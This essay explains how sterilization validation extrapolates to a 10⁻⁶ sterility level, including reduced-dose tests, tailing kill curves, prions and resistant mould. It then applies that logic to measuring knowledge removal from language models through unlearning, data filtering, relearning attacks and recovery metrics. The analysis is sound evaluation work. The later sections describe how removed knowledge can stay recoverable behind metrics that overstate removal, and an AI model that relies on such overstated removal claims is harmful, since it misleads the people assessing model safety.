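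AAMI takes the distribution from a 1979 publication by Whitby and Gelda and describes it as "a rationalized choice". USP traces the figures to data from medical device manufacturers and to the literature. The figures therefore describe what other products carried decades ago, and a manufacturer who uses Method 1 never measures the rare classes on its own product. Martell Winters of the testing company Nelson Labs reports in *Microbiological Resistance / Population C* (2023) that the distribution has been the benchmark since the early 1980s, and that analysis of it reveals a "potential Achilles heel" that the industry is discussing.

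A product could pass this check and still exceed the limit on survivors. In an invented example, three syringes in ten carry a single organism with a D-value of 5 kGy, a little above the most resistant class in the distribution, and every other organism has a D-value of 1.0 kGy. At 8.0 kGy about 0.75% of the syringes stay contaminated, so the product passes 96% of the time, more often than one with exactly the standard resistances. At 21.3 kGy it has about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ survivors per syringe, sixteen times the limit.

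The check is also weaker for cleaner products. Aoshuang and Tallentire (1999), in *Radiation sterilization*, ran the method on hypothetical populations of many sizes and resistances. They found it generally reliable and safe, but its ability to detect unusually resistant populations declined as the bioburden fell. In the table, the verification dose is 38% of the full dose at 104 organisms but only 12% at 0.10 organisms, which may explain the decline, since there is less killing to observe and more to extrapolate.

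If every D-value in the distribution doubled, a product with 104 organisms per item would have about 29% of its items still contaminated at the verification dose and would almost always fail. A product with 0.10 organisms per item would have only 2.9% still contaminated and would pass 45% of the time, even though the probability of a contaminated item after the full dose would be nearly eighty times the permitted 10⁻⁶.

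### What 100 items can show

If the true share of contaminated items at the verification dose is *p*, the number of positives among 100 follows a binomial distribution. The product passes with probability

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100 *p* (1 − *p*)⁹⁹ + 4,950 *p*² (1 − *p*)⁹⁸

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two positives. At *p* = 1% they are 0.366, 0.370 and 0.185, which gives a 0.92 chance of passing. AAMI cites this as its reason for allowing two positives, since a limit of zero would reject almost two-thirds of products that behave exactly as the table predicts. The last column below is for the smaller test used in the VDmax method, which allows one positive in ten.

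| True share contaminated at the reduced dose | Chance of at most 2 positives in 100 (Method 1) | Chance of at most 1 positive in 10 (VDmax) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 3% | 42% | 97% |
| 5% | 12% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 74% |
| 20% | practically 0 | 38% |

Two positives in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% (at 95% confidence), and even zero positives would show only that the rate is below about 3%. The experiment therefore supports the claim only down to a rate of roughly one contaminated item in a hundred. The remaining four orders of magnitude, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, depend on the assumed resistances.

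Irradiating more items at a higher dose would not let the laboratory check much lower probabilities of contamination, because false positives would outnumber genuine ones, as they would in a test of finished products. AAMI puts the false-positive rate at about one in a thousand, so among 10,000 items irradiated at the dose for a sterility assurance level of 10⁻⁴, the laboratory would expect one genuine positive and about ten false ones.

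The test is run at a reduced dose, where some items should still be contaminated, because failures at the full dose are too rare for a small sample to detect reliably. Suppose the manufacturer tested the product with 104 organisms and doubled D-values after the full 21.3 kGy. About 1.3 items in a thousand would still be contaminated, which is 1,300 times the limit, yet a sample of 100 would contain no contaminated items 88% of the time. At 8.0 kGy, the same sample size exposes the problem almost every time, because the laboratory finds around 29 positives instead of the roughly one predicted by the table. The standard for such tests of sterility, ISO 11737-2, covers only items that have had a reduced treatment and excludes testing for the release of finished product.

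Method 1 applies this principle in only one direction. It fails a product with too many positives but accepts one with none. A manufacturer whose organisms are all weak will see no positives year after year. It learns that its organisms are no tougher than the table assumes at this dose, but not how much weaker they are, so it probably uses more radiation than it needs.

### VDmax and Method 2

Many manufacturers already have a dose in mind, often 25 kGy, and only want to show that it is enough. They can use the VDmax method, which Kowalski and Tallentire proposed. Croonenborghs compares it with Method 1 in *3 Methods to Establish the Sterilization Dose of a Medical Device*, a paper from the sterilization company Sterigenics. The manufacturer again measures the bioburden of three batches, but irradiates only ten items, at a dose predicted to leave one in ten contaminated. This takes about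 40 items, compared with 130 for Method 1. The 25 kGy version is limited to products with at most 1,000 organisms. According to STERIS's *ISO11137 Method 1 & VD Max Dose Studies*, the product passes if at most one item tests positive.

In *What Is Considered Conforming Product for Underdosed Radiation-Sterilized Product?*, Winters, Schlecht and colleagues give a verification dose of 8.6 kGy for 300 organisms. At that dose, about 1.8% of items would be contaminated in a product with the standard resistances, and the product would pass 99% of the time. It has a safety margin because Method 1 would require only about 23 kGy.

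Ten items alone are very little evidence. One positive in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%, and the extrapolation must now cover five orders of magnitude. ISO justifies the small sample with field trials and with computer evaluations in which changing the share of items expected to stay contaminated had little effect on the outcome. It also requires a direct link between the result at the reduced dose and 10⁻⁶ at the chosen dose. An older procedure for 25 kGy lacked that link, and Aoshuang and Tallentire found that at low bioburdens the procedure could reject products that did reach 10⁻⁶.

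Method 2 measures the microbes' resistance instead of assuming it. In AAMI's version, the manufacturer irradiates 20 items from each of three batches at nine or more doses, usually 2 kGy apart, and counts the contaminated items at each dose. The manufacturer then tests the dose that seems to leave one in 100 items contaminated on 100 more items, estimates the D-value of the microbes that survive it, and uses that value to extrapolate. In AAMI's worked example, the 10⁻² dose is 9.0 kGy and each further tenfold reduction takes 3.21 kGy, so reaching 10⁻⁶ takes 9.0 + 4 × 3.21, or 21.8 kGy.

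That is still four logs of extrapolation, and the slope is estimated partly by rule of thumb. AAMI's formula for the D-value of the survivors in this example is 2 kGy plus a fifth of the difference between the dose at which about one item in twenty is clean and the dose at which about one in a hundred is still contaminated. AAMI says computer simulations established that the extrapolation is valid for populations whose resistances had been measured. By Croonenborghs's count, the method takes at least 580 items, and he notes that it gives a lower dose than Method 1 for the same product.

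### Quarterly audits

The organisms on a product can change after the validation, for instance when the factory changes a supplier or its water. For products in regular production, the 1994 edition therefore requires an audit every three months. The manufacturer takes 110 items from a randomly chosen batch, counts the organisms on ten of them, and irradiates the other 100 at the original verification dose.

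If an audit finds at most two positives, the manufacturer can keep the dose. With three or four, it must raise the dose at once and may then retest. With five or six, it must establish the dose again, and it can use a raised dose in the meantime only if the bioburden has gone up. Five or more positives without a higher bioburden suggest that the organisms have become more resistant, which would invalidate the table for that product. AAMI's example is a device with an average of 382 organisms and a dose of 12.9 kGy for an SAL of 10⁻³. An audit finds four positives and 652 organisms. The manufacturer multiplies the original count by ten and looks up the result in the table, which gives a new dose of 16.3 kGy.

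A single audit can easily miss a modest rise in contamination. If the share of units still contaminated after the verification dose rises from 1% to 3%, the product has a 42% chance of passing the next audit, but only about a 3% chance of passing four in a row. The audits would also raise at least one false alarm in 28% of years for a product that stays at exactly 1%.

Years of good audits strengthen the 10⁻⁶ claim only a little. Ten years of quarterly audits with no positives would give 4,000 clean items, enough to put the rate of positives at the verification dose below about one in 1,300, provided the product had not changed in that time. But every item received the reduced dose, so the rare, tough organisms that matter at the full dose would remain almost as poorly tested as before.

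According to Sotera Health, the parent company of Sterigenics and Nelson Labs, the 2025 edition of ISO 11137-1 dropped the requirement for monthly bioburden tests on products with few organisms and low doses. Bioburden for these products is still counted in the quarterly audit. ISO did not want to penalize manufacturers for running a clean process. However, the reduced-dose test is least able to detect resistant organisms on these same products. The change led to long discussions about how to demonstrate 10⁻⁶ for them, and to new guidance in the standard's annex.

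### The same design for a language model

To copy this experiment, a developer would have to weaken a removal procedure and predict how much knowledge survives. The weaker version might use fewer unlearning steps, or a data filter that lets through a known share of the unwanted documents. The prediction has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, for example that the model will still correctly answer one in a hundred of the forget-domain questions it could answer before. If the model answers ten in a hundred instead, the claim for the full-strength procedure loses its support, even if tests find no remaining knowledge in the fully treated model.

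Method 1 needs only a count of organisms for its prediction because the table supplies their resistances. No such table seems to have been published for knowledge in language models, so a developer would have to start as in Method 2, by applying the removal at several strengths and measuring the result at each.

The questions would also need a very low false-positive rate. A model that was never trained on the knowledge would get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If a model still knew the answer to one question in a hundred, its expected score on 100 questions would rise by less than one, while chance alone typically moves the score by about four. Questions that call for a specific written answer would come closer to the one false positive in a thousand that AAMI reports for sterility tests.

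If the weakened removal appears to leave no knowledge behind, the procedure may be stronger than predicted, or the questions may fail to detect knowledge that is still in the weights. A relearning test on the partly treated model would help to distinguish these explanations.

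## Recognising when the extrapolation is wrong

A kill curve can run straight over the range that is easy to measure and then flatten. This flattening, called tailing, happens when a few organisms survive much longer than the rest because they are tougher or something around them shields them. A manufacturer that extrapolates from the straight part will then calculate a probability of contamination that is far too low, even if its product has passed every test.

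### Ten tough spores in a million

Suppose an indicator carries a million spores. Ten of them have a D-value of 5 minutes, and the rest have a D-value of 1 minute. After *t* minutes the expected number of survivors is

*N*(*t*) = 999,990 × 10^(−*t*) + 10 × 10^(−*t*/5)

| Exposure (minutes) | Ordinary spores left | Tough spores left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,990 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1,003 |
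| 5 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 9.1 | 0.0008 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 18.2 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |

An experimenter who counted colonies every minute for the first five minutes would get an almost perfect straight line, off by at most 0.04 of a log. The tough spores outnumber the ordinary ones only after about 6 minutes. By then roughly one survivor per indicator is left, too few for colony counts to be useful.

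Suppose the manufacturer runs a half cycle of 9.1 minutes with 20 of these indicators, and all of them come up clean. The usual calculation gives a mean of 0.15 survivors or less per indicator, which is a reduction of 6.8 logs. Doubling this to 13.6 logs for the full cycle predicts 2 × 10⁻⁸ survivors per indicator. The real figure after 18.2 minutes is 2 × 10⁻³, about 100,000 times higher, because the second half of the cycle removes only 1.8 logs.

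This error makes the estimate too low by a factor of 100,000, however tough the ten spores are. If *m* spores survive the half cycle, the manufacturer assumes that the second half will cut them by the same factor as the first half cut the original million, leaving *m*²/10⁶. But the survivors all come from the group of ten, so the second half cuts them by the factor that applied to those ten, leaving *m*²/10.

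At 9.1 minutes, 20 indicators would all come up clean only one time in twenty. Three indicators would all come up clean 64% of the time, and the manufacturer would then claim 10⁻⁶. A longer half cycle passes more often and leaves fewer survivors. With a 15-minute half cycle, 20 indicators pass 82% of the time, but the full 30 minutes still leave 10⁻⁵ survivors per indicator, ten times the limit. Reaching 10⁻⁶ takes 35 minutes, compared with the 12 predicted by the straight line. The removal curve for an unlearning procedure might flatten in a similar way, with most of the forget domain gone early and a remainder that further steps barely reduce.

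### The case against 10⁻⁶ for non-thermal methods

Von Woedtke and Kramer found such curves when they treated spores of *Bacillus subtilis* with gentle physical and chemical sterilization methods that don't rely on heat. None of their curves was straight between 10⁶ and 10⁻² spores per item, and some fell steeply and then flattened sharply.

They see no safe way to extend such a curve to 10⁻⁶. Extending the steep part gives treatments that are much too short, and extending the flat part gives treatments too extreme to use. Nobody knows whether the curve flattens again in the four logs below 10⁻². They conclude that manufacturers cannot guarantee 10⁻⁶ for non-thermal processes, and that only steam and dry heat should count as sterilization in the traditional sense. They also suggest that the flattening may be a general property of non-thermal killing, not only a result of mixed populations.

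In an older experiment by Seidl and colleagues, 1 kGy of radiation killed 99.9% of the test organisms, but the remaining 0.1% needed at least five times that dose. Spicher warned in 1993 that the usual tests may miss the most resistant organisms altogether. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If one indicator in a hundred carries a tough spore with a D-value of 20 minutes, and all other spores have a D-value of 1 minute, a half cycle of 8 minutes with 20 indicators passes about three times in four. Most such tests contain no tough spore. After the full 16 minutes, about 1.6 indicators in a thousand are still contaminated.

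Their evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody should extend the straight part of a curve that already bends within the measured range. A non-thermal process can also give a straight line, as Richards and colleagues reported over eight logs with nitrogen dioxide. A bend doesn't always rule out extrapolation either. The radiation tables in Method 1 allow for one, so their weakness lies in the assumed resistances. Heat also leaves tails, as prion experiments show, so whether a method is thermal is a poor guide to whether its extrapolation is safe.

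The choice of equation also matters. Heinrich, Zunabovic and colleagues (2016), in *Previous Homologous and Heterologous Stress Exposure Induces Tolerance Development to Pulsed Light*, killed the food-poisoning bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* with flashes of intense light and found that a straight line did not describe the results well. Two other equations did. One is a straight line with a tail:

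*N*(*t*) = (*N₀* − *N*_res) e^(−*kt*) + *N*_res

Here *N*_res is a residual population that the treatment never kills. The other is the Weibull model, which treats resistance as varying from cell to cell:

log *N* = log *N₀* − (*t*/δ)^*p*

With *p* = 1 this is a straight line, and δ is the D-value. With *p* below 1 the curve flattens. If *p* is 0.5, doubling an exposure that gives 6 logs of reduction gives only 8.5, and reaching 12 takes four times the original exposure. With the tail equation, no exposure reaches 10⁻⁶ unless *N*_res is below it. So two equations that both fit the data can give different answers about whether the target is reachable, and colony counts can't show which is right. Heinrich and colleagues worked with growing bacteria rather than spores, so little can be inferred from their results about any particular sterilizer, but anyone who fits a curve and extends it faces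 the same problem.

Von Woedtke and Kramer would have manufacturers rely mostly on what they can measure. For a non-thermal process, they ask for a reduction of at least five logs, measured down to 10⁻² with test items that carry small numbers of highly resistant organisms. The manufacturer would then extrapolate only one more log, to 10⁻³. In the example with ten tough spores, the manufacturer would measure 10⁻² at 15 minutes, find from the tail that each further log takes 5 minutes, and stop at 20 minutes, when the actual level is 10⁻³, as claimed.

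This is the basis for the lowest of their three tiers, 10⁻³ for heat-sensitive reusable devices. They would accept that level only if validated cleaning has already removed more than four logs. For products outside the three tiers, they would replace the number with proof of the greatest killing effect that an experiment can show, and label the products "microbiologically safe for the designated use".

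### Prions on surgical instruments

A straight kill curve can still mislead if it was measured on something easier to destroy than the actual contaminant. Steam sterilisation cycles are designed on the assumption that bacterial spores are the hardest thing to destroy, but prions are harder. Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein misfold, causing fatal brain diseases such as Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. They aren't microorganisms, so an instrument could carry prions and still meet a definition of sterile that mentions only viable microorganisms.

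An early warning came from a vaccine against the louping-ill virus. *Resistance of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Prions to Inactivation* recounts how numerous sheep developed scrapie after receiving it. The makers had prepared the vaccine from sheep brains, spinal cords and spleens, treated it with formalin and certified it free of viruses, but the certification did not cover prions.

Mohri, Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in *A two-step processing method is recommended*, tested whether steam destroys the prions behind most cases of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease that people have caught from others. They soaked short steel wires, standing in for surgical instruments, in a 10% suspension of patients' brain tissue and dried them overnight. They then treated the wires and implanted them in the brains of mice bred to be susceptible to human prions. The tissue came from one patient with a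 type called M1 and two with a type called V2.

| Treatment of the wires | Mice infected, M1 | Mice infected, V2 (first patient) | Mice infected, V2 (second patient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Steam at 121 °C, 20 minutes | 6 of 6 | 11 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| Steam at 134 °C, 20 minutes | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Boiling in detergent, 5 minutes | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
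| Boiling in detergent, then steam at 121 °C | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The World Health Organization recommends 18 minutes at 134 °C, slightly less than the 20 minutes that left every M1 wire infectious. By the F₀ formula, 20 minutes at 134 °C equal about 400 minutes at 121 °C, which would give more than 260 log reductions of the usual indicator spores, whose D-value is 1.5 minutes. A cycle can therefore have a very large calculated margin for spores and still fail to protect against prions.

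The extra heat also seems to have made no difference against M1. Mice with wires treated at 121 °C fell ill after 251 days on average, and those with wires treated at 134 °C after 250, although the hotter cycle should be 20 times as lethal according to the formula. Mice with untreated wires fell ill after 174 days, so steam probably destroyed some of the prions and left a fraction that more heat hardly affected. Incubation time is a crude measure, though, and the groups were small.

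Two older experiments on scrapie fit that pattern. Rohwer (1984), in *Virus-like sensitivity of the scrapie agent to heat inactivation*, found that heating to 100 °C or above quickly destroyed most of the infectivity but left small resistant subpopulations. A bacterial virus left a similar tail at 60 °C, but only when mixed with brain tissue, which suggests that the surroundings can create a tail. Taylor, Fernie and colleagues (1998), in *Observations on thermostable subpopulations of the unconventional agents*, autoclaved scrapie material a second time and found very little further loss of infectivity. They suggest that heat quickly fixes the protein in smeared, dried tissue and so protects it from the rest of the treatment. If so, the first half of a cycle can make the second half less effective, while the half-cycle method assumes that both halves achieve the same kill.

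Prion strains also differ in heat resistance. *Effect of incineration, co‐incineration and combustion on TSE hazards*, a 2025 review, reports that one strain of cattle prion survived 20 minutes at 400 °C and a laboratory strain of scrapie survived 15 minutes at 600 °C. It concludes that strain, surrounding material and pretreatment affect heat resistance so much that results from one set of conditions may not apply to another.

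For M1, detergent and steam together worked where neither did alone, but the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. Mohri and colleagues put the remaining infectivity at 10⁻⁸ because none of the six mice fell ill. In their dilution tests, wires coated with a 10⁻⁷ dilution of brain infected one mouse in six, so six mice given such wires would all stay healthy about a third of the time. That dilution is only six logs weaker than the 10% suspension on the test wires. The experiment therefore supports a reduction of around six logs, which is a good result but well short of an SAL of 10⁻⁶ for an instrument that starts with this much brain tissue on it.

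Known harm from instruments is rare. *Correlation between Bioassay and Protein Misfolding Cyclic Amplification* reports about 500 cases of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease caused by medical treatment worldwide, most of them from brain membrane grafts and contaminated growth hormone. *Vaporized Hydrogen Peroxide and Ozone Gas Synergistically Reduce Prion Infectivity* mentions several reported cases of transmission through instruments used on patients who did not yet have symptoms.

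### Mould in sterile cotton

The other case involves an ordinary organism that validations had overlooked. In a mid-1990s letter to manufacturers, FDA reported that since August 1993 it had learned of several instances of mould in devices made of Chinese cotton and labelled sterile. Cotton devices include surgical sponges, drapes and wound dressings. The main mould was *Pyronema domesticum*, which FDA believed to be harmless to patients. One manufacturer had found it resistant to standard cycles of ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, and to standard doses of gamma radiation. Companies responded by running two processes in sequence, such as steam and then ethylene oxide.

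FDA did not endorse any of these combinations. It told manufacturers to validate their own cycles with *P. domesticum* itself, placed on the product where the load is hardest to sterilize, and to count moulds and yeasts as well as bacteria in the bioburden. It also warned that some slow-growing organisms might take up to 30 days of incubation to appear after irradiation. A laboratory that stopped at the traditional 14 days could therefore have recorded contaminated cotton as clean.

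Richter and Barnard (2002), in *The radiation resistance of ascospores and sclerotia of Pyronema domesticum*, measured a D-value of 2.83 kGy for the mould's ascospores, one of its two dormant forms. *Bacillus pumilus*, the bacterium that manufacturers had used as an indicator for radiation sterilisation, has a D-value of 1.7 kGy. A dose of 20.4 kGy therefore reduces the indicator by 12 logs but the ascospores by only 7.2.

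A dose of 25 kGy still reduces the mould's ascospores by 8.8 logs, enough to reach 10⁻⁶ if an item carries no more than about 680 of them. Whether a standard dose is sufficient therefore depends on how many are present, which may be why one manufacturer found the mould resistant although its D-value is well within the range that Method 1 assumes. Method 1 should also expose a serious problem, but only if the laboratory waits long enough for the mould to grow. If each item carried 104 ascospores and no other organisms, about 14% of items would still be contaminated at the verification dose of 8.0 kGy, and the product would almost certainly fail.

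Manufacturers still treat *Pyronema* as a specific hazard. In September 2022, Teleflex recalled batches of surgical sponges because they had not been irradiated to eliminate it (FDA, 2023).

### How much margin there is in practice

The main reply is that real products carry far fewer organisms than indicators. If a syringe carries 100 organisms with the same mixture of resistances as in the example, one syringe in a thousand has one of the more resistant organisms. After the 18.2-minute cycle, about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the syringes are still contaminated. This meets the limit even though the extrapolation was wrong by five orders of magnitude, because the high count on the indicator compensates for the error.

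Reusable instruments have a further margin of safety. Von Woedtke and Kramer estimate that validated cleaning reduces contamination by at least two logs and chemical disinfection by another five, so it has usually fallen by at least seven logs before an instrument enters the sterilizer. They regard the overkill level as disproportionately high compared with the contamination that instruments pick up after sterilization. Even in an empty operating theatre with the best ventilation, German standards allow up to 10 bacteria-carrying particles per cubic metre of filtered air, and the surgical team adds more. Von Woedtke and Kramer also argue that insisting on 10⁻⁶ wastes money and energy and keeps gentler methods off the market.

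The same authors think that 10⁻⁶ is unproven and that many cycles are harsher than patients need. These views are compatible, since a process can be safe without anyone knowing its SAL. But they also cite the mathematical work of Bliem and Nowak, who criticize the industry for having spent decades using extreme safety margins to excuse an inadequate theory.

The margin also depends on the assumption that the tough organisms are rare. If one syringe in ten carried a tough organism from the example, 18.2 minutes would leave about 2 × 10⁻⁵ of the syringes contaminated, over twenty times the limit. Nor can anyone simply add the seven logs from cleaning to the logs from the sterilizer if the same organism resists both. For M1 prions, the margin depends on the washing temperature. Mohri and colleagues found that a hospital detergent at 50 °C left at least four of every five or six mice infected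 at every concentration, while the same detergent at 90 °C worked well if it was strong enough.

### Products that cannot withstand the full treatment

Some products would melt, corrode or stop working before they reached a sterility assurance level of 10⁻⁶. Infection Control Today reports that the 2011 revision of AAMI's standard lets manufacturers choose 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ for these products after a risk assessment. The 2003 edition allowed the same levels, but its wording was so strict that a company that wanted to use one of them for a graft, for example, had to prove that nobody in the world could sterilize a similar device to 10⁻⁶.

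The alternative to terminal sterilisation is aseptic manufacturing, which costs more and is not necessarily safer. Around one unit in a thousand is contaminated, though automated lines do better. If a device can tolerate only a terminal process that reaches 10⁻⁴, insisting on 10⁻⁶ could push the manufacturer towards a process with ten times as many contaminated units.

A less demanding SAL doesn't correct a bad extrapolation, however. In the example with ten tough spores, extending the straight part of the curve predicts 10⁻³ survivors per indicator at 9 minutes, but the real figure is 0.16, which is 160 times higher. The standard's exception is for products that are too delicate, while von Woedtke and Kramer's lowest tier is for processes whose curves can't be measured any further. An assessor who sees a claim of 10⁻³ should ask which of these reasons applies.

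### Warning signs for an assessor

Several things in a validation file should make an assessor doubt the extrapolation:

- The evidence consists only of clean half cycles. Without survivors at some shorter exposure, nobody has measured a slope.
- The curve looks straight only as a whole. A separate fit to the last two measured logs will show whether the killing slows down there, which a high R² for the full curve can hide.
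- Indicators still show growth at exposures where the line predicts almost none. In the example, the line predicts 0.02 positives among 20 indicators at 9 minutes, while the tough spores produce about three.
- Survivors cluster. If the mean is 0.15 per indicator and they scatter by chance, an indicator with three or more should turn up about once in 2,000. Several of those suggest clumps of organisms or dried material that shields them.
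- A second identical exposure kills a much smaller fraction than the first, as Taylor and colleagues found. The laboratory can also grow the survivors and test their offspring. If these are tougher than the original population, the tail comes from inherited resistance. If they are not, shielding is more likely.
- The manufacturer chose its indicator by convention and never compared it with organisms from its own product or raw materials. A new supplier makes this more serious, as the cotton case shows.
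- Longer incubation or a different growth medium turns clean items into contaminated ones.
- The validation used clean surfaces, but in use the product arrives with blood or tissue dried onto it.

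## Deciding what to count as dose and survivor in an AI model

A kill curve plots surviving microbes, counted as colonies on a plate, against dose, such as minutes in a sterilizer. To draw one for a language model, a developer has to choose what counts as a survivor and what counts as dose. Until then, a phrase like "a six-log reduction in hazardous knowledge" has no definite meaning.

| Sterilization | Closest counterpart in a language model |
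|---|---|
| Item | One trained model, meaning one set of weights |
| Organism | One fact that nobody could work out from the others |
| Bioburden | Number of such facts the model can supply before removal, or amount of forget-domain text in its training data |
| Dose | Number of unlearning steps, share of text filtered out, or amount of noise mixed into the weights |
| Survivor | Knowledge that is easier to get out of the model than out of a never-trained one |
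| Sterile item | A never-trained model |
| Incubation in broth | A relearning test |
| Sterile package | Limits on further training, documents and tools after release |

None of these matches is exact. A manufacturer sterilizes thousands of syringes the same way and can sacrifice a hundred to learn about the rest, while a developer usually releases one model. Repeating the training and the removal with a different random seed would produce a second item, but would require a second training run. How to interpret a probability for a batch of one is a separate problem. Test questions can't count as separate items, because they all go to the same weights and a single flaw in the removal can affect every answer.

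### Facts as organisms

Facts are easy to count, but a removed fact can be recovered from related facts left in the model, whereas a dead spore on a syringe stays dead whatever survives next to it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, give the example of a model that can no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. Their benchmark turns single facts into questions of six logical forms. One question asks on which continent a certain Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France.

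Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, looked for facts that are more like separate organisms, with each answer practically impossible to guess from the others or from the rest of the training data. One of their sets covers the years of major twentieth-century events, and another covers randomly generated birthdays, which they first had to teach the model. They also filtered WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons, because some of its questions test skills and others depend on the same piece of information.

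Even unrelated facts can return together if the removal procedure hides them all in the same way. If a model has learned to refuse questions about a whole subject, undoing the refusal may make every fact in that subject recoverable. The Poisson formula in fraction-negative counting assumes that facts survive independently, so 157 facts that return together provide little more evidence than one.

Skills fit the scheme worse than facts. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that their filter removes text related to medical knowledge, while the target is text that improves medical ability. These two kinds of text overlap only partly, and nobody has a natural unit for counting medical ability.

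The starting load is easier to establish, since the developer can test the original model first. Without that test, a model that never had the knowledge could appear to have had it removed, just as a syringe that was clean to begin with would pass a sterility test. Xu and colleagues note that a benchmark gives a distorted picture of removal when its targets don't match what the model knew.

How the model acquired the knowledge matters too. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that knowledge from the original training fades more slowly under unlearning than knowledge added later by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). It argues mathematically that, under its assumptions, a developer can undo fine-tuned knowledge without losing other abilities by going back to the earlier weights, while forgetting original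 knowledge always weakens some other ability. Facts planted for a test may therefore be easier to remove than the ones the developer cares about.

### What could serve as a dose

A dose is useful if the operator can set it before seeing the result and if equal additions reduce the survivors by similar proportions. Minutes at 121 °C meet both conditions, which is why engineers can add them up in F₀.

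The number of unlearning steps has only the first property. RMU, a common unlearning method, pushes a model's internal activations on text from the domain to be forgotten towards a random direction. Rathi and Radford ran it for 1,000 steps, well past the point where the model's error on that text began to level off. Doubling the steps from 1,000 would double the nominal dose but change little.

For data filtering, the natural dose is the share of forget-domain text that the filter catches. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, vary the "undiscovered forget percentage", the share that the labels miss. A filter that misses 10% achieves one log reduction of the text, and one that misses 1% achieves two. They cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of such text, or 1.7 logs. More than half of what it flags is harmless, and using it discards over 8%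 of the training data.

These log reductions add up only if successive filters make independent mistakes. Running the same classifier a second time removes nothing new, and a different classifier that misses the same oddly worded documents adds less than the log reduction it achieves alone. A log reduction in text also doesn't guarantee the same log reduction in knowledge. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short French passages inside English documents.

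Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, offer a dose with a clearer upper end. They begin with a model that already suppresses the unwanted ability and mix random noise into its weights:

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*) *θ* + *αβN*

*θ* stands for the model's weights, *N* for random weights of the kind used to start a new model, *β* for the scale of the noise, and *α* for the mixing share. At *α* = 0 the weights do not change. At *α* = 1 and *β* = 1 the old weights are gone and the developer is training a new model from scratch. Training the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one, a process called distillation, then repairs it.

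Each round of mixing multiplies the remaining share of the old weights by 1 − *α*. Two rounds at *α* = 0.6, without repair in between, leave 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, the same as one round at *α* = 0.84. The quantity −log₁₀(1 − *α*) therefore adds up across rounds, as exposure time does in sterilization. The largest *α* in the series is 0.8, or 0.7 logs. But this is a reduction in old weights, and an experiment would have to show whether knowledge falls at the same rate.

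### Four measures of what is left

| Measure | Formula | Value if nothing was removed | Value if removal is complete | Log reductions it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above chance | (*a*ᵤ − *c*) / (*a*ₒ − *c*) | 1 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Separate facts recovered | The same, after retraining on other facts | 1 | 0 | About 1 with 157 questions |
| Relearning cost | *T*ᵤ / *T*₀ | 0 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
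| Compute slowdown | *C*_f / *C*_b | 1× | A finite value that depends on the domain | Not a log reduction |

In the table, *a*ₒ and *a*ᵤ are the model's accuracy before and after removal, and *c* is the accuracy from guessing. *T*ᵤ and *T*₀ are the amounts of training text that the unlearned model and the never-trained model need to reach the original model's performance. *C*_f is the compute used to train on filtered data, and *C*_b is the compute that would reach the same result with unfiltered data.

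**Accuracy above chance.** Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right before unlearning and 30.5% after. Its accuracy has fallen from 55 points above chance to 5.5, a tenfold or one-log reduction. A two-log reduction would bring it to 25.55%, which is very hard to tell from 25%. With 157 questions, a model that scores exactly at chance supports a claim of about one log at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of 1.9 logs takes 10,000 questions.

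Verifying each further log (tenfold) reduction takes a hundred times as many questions, because the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Six logs would therefore take about 1.7 trillion questions. With questions that require written answers nobody could guess, each further log would take only ten times as many, as with items in the sterility test, until false positives dominate the results.

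Not every published score subtracts the guessing. Qian and colleagues use

Forget Quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before)

The largest reported reduction in accuracy for any method, model and question type is 88.6%, which leaves 11.4% of the original accuracy, a 0.94-log reduction. Some values are negative because the model answered certain questions better after unlearning. On a kill curve, these would mean more survivors than the starting load, which makes no sense.

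**Share of separate facts recovered.** Deeb and Roger split their independent facts at random into a set *T*, which they give to an attacker, and a set *V*, which they hold back. After unlearning both sets, they retrain the model on *T* and test it on *V*. Learning one random birthday can't teach another, so any answers that return must have been in the weights. They define

Recovery Rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after retraining)

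With four answer options, the ratio of the score after removal to the original score doesn't fall to zero. If the original model scores 80%, complete removal gives 25/80, or 0.31, so the chance score has to be subtracted from both scores before taking the logarithm. For the same original model, the 88% recovery in the headline result would imply a reduction of less than a tenth of a log.

Qian and colleagues define "Recovery Rate" as the share of successfully unlearned questions that the model answers again after an attack, so it excludes answers that unlearning left intact. If unlearning leaves 20% of the answers intact and an attack restores 30% of the others, the recovery rate is 30% but the surviving share is 44%. Using the recovery rate as the surviving share would overstate the reduction as 0.52 logs instead of 0.36.

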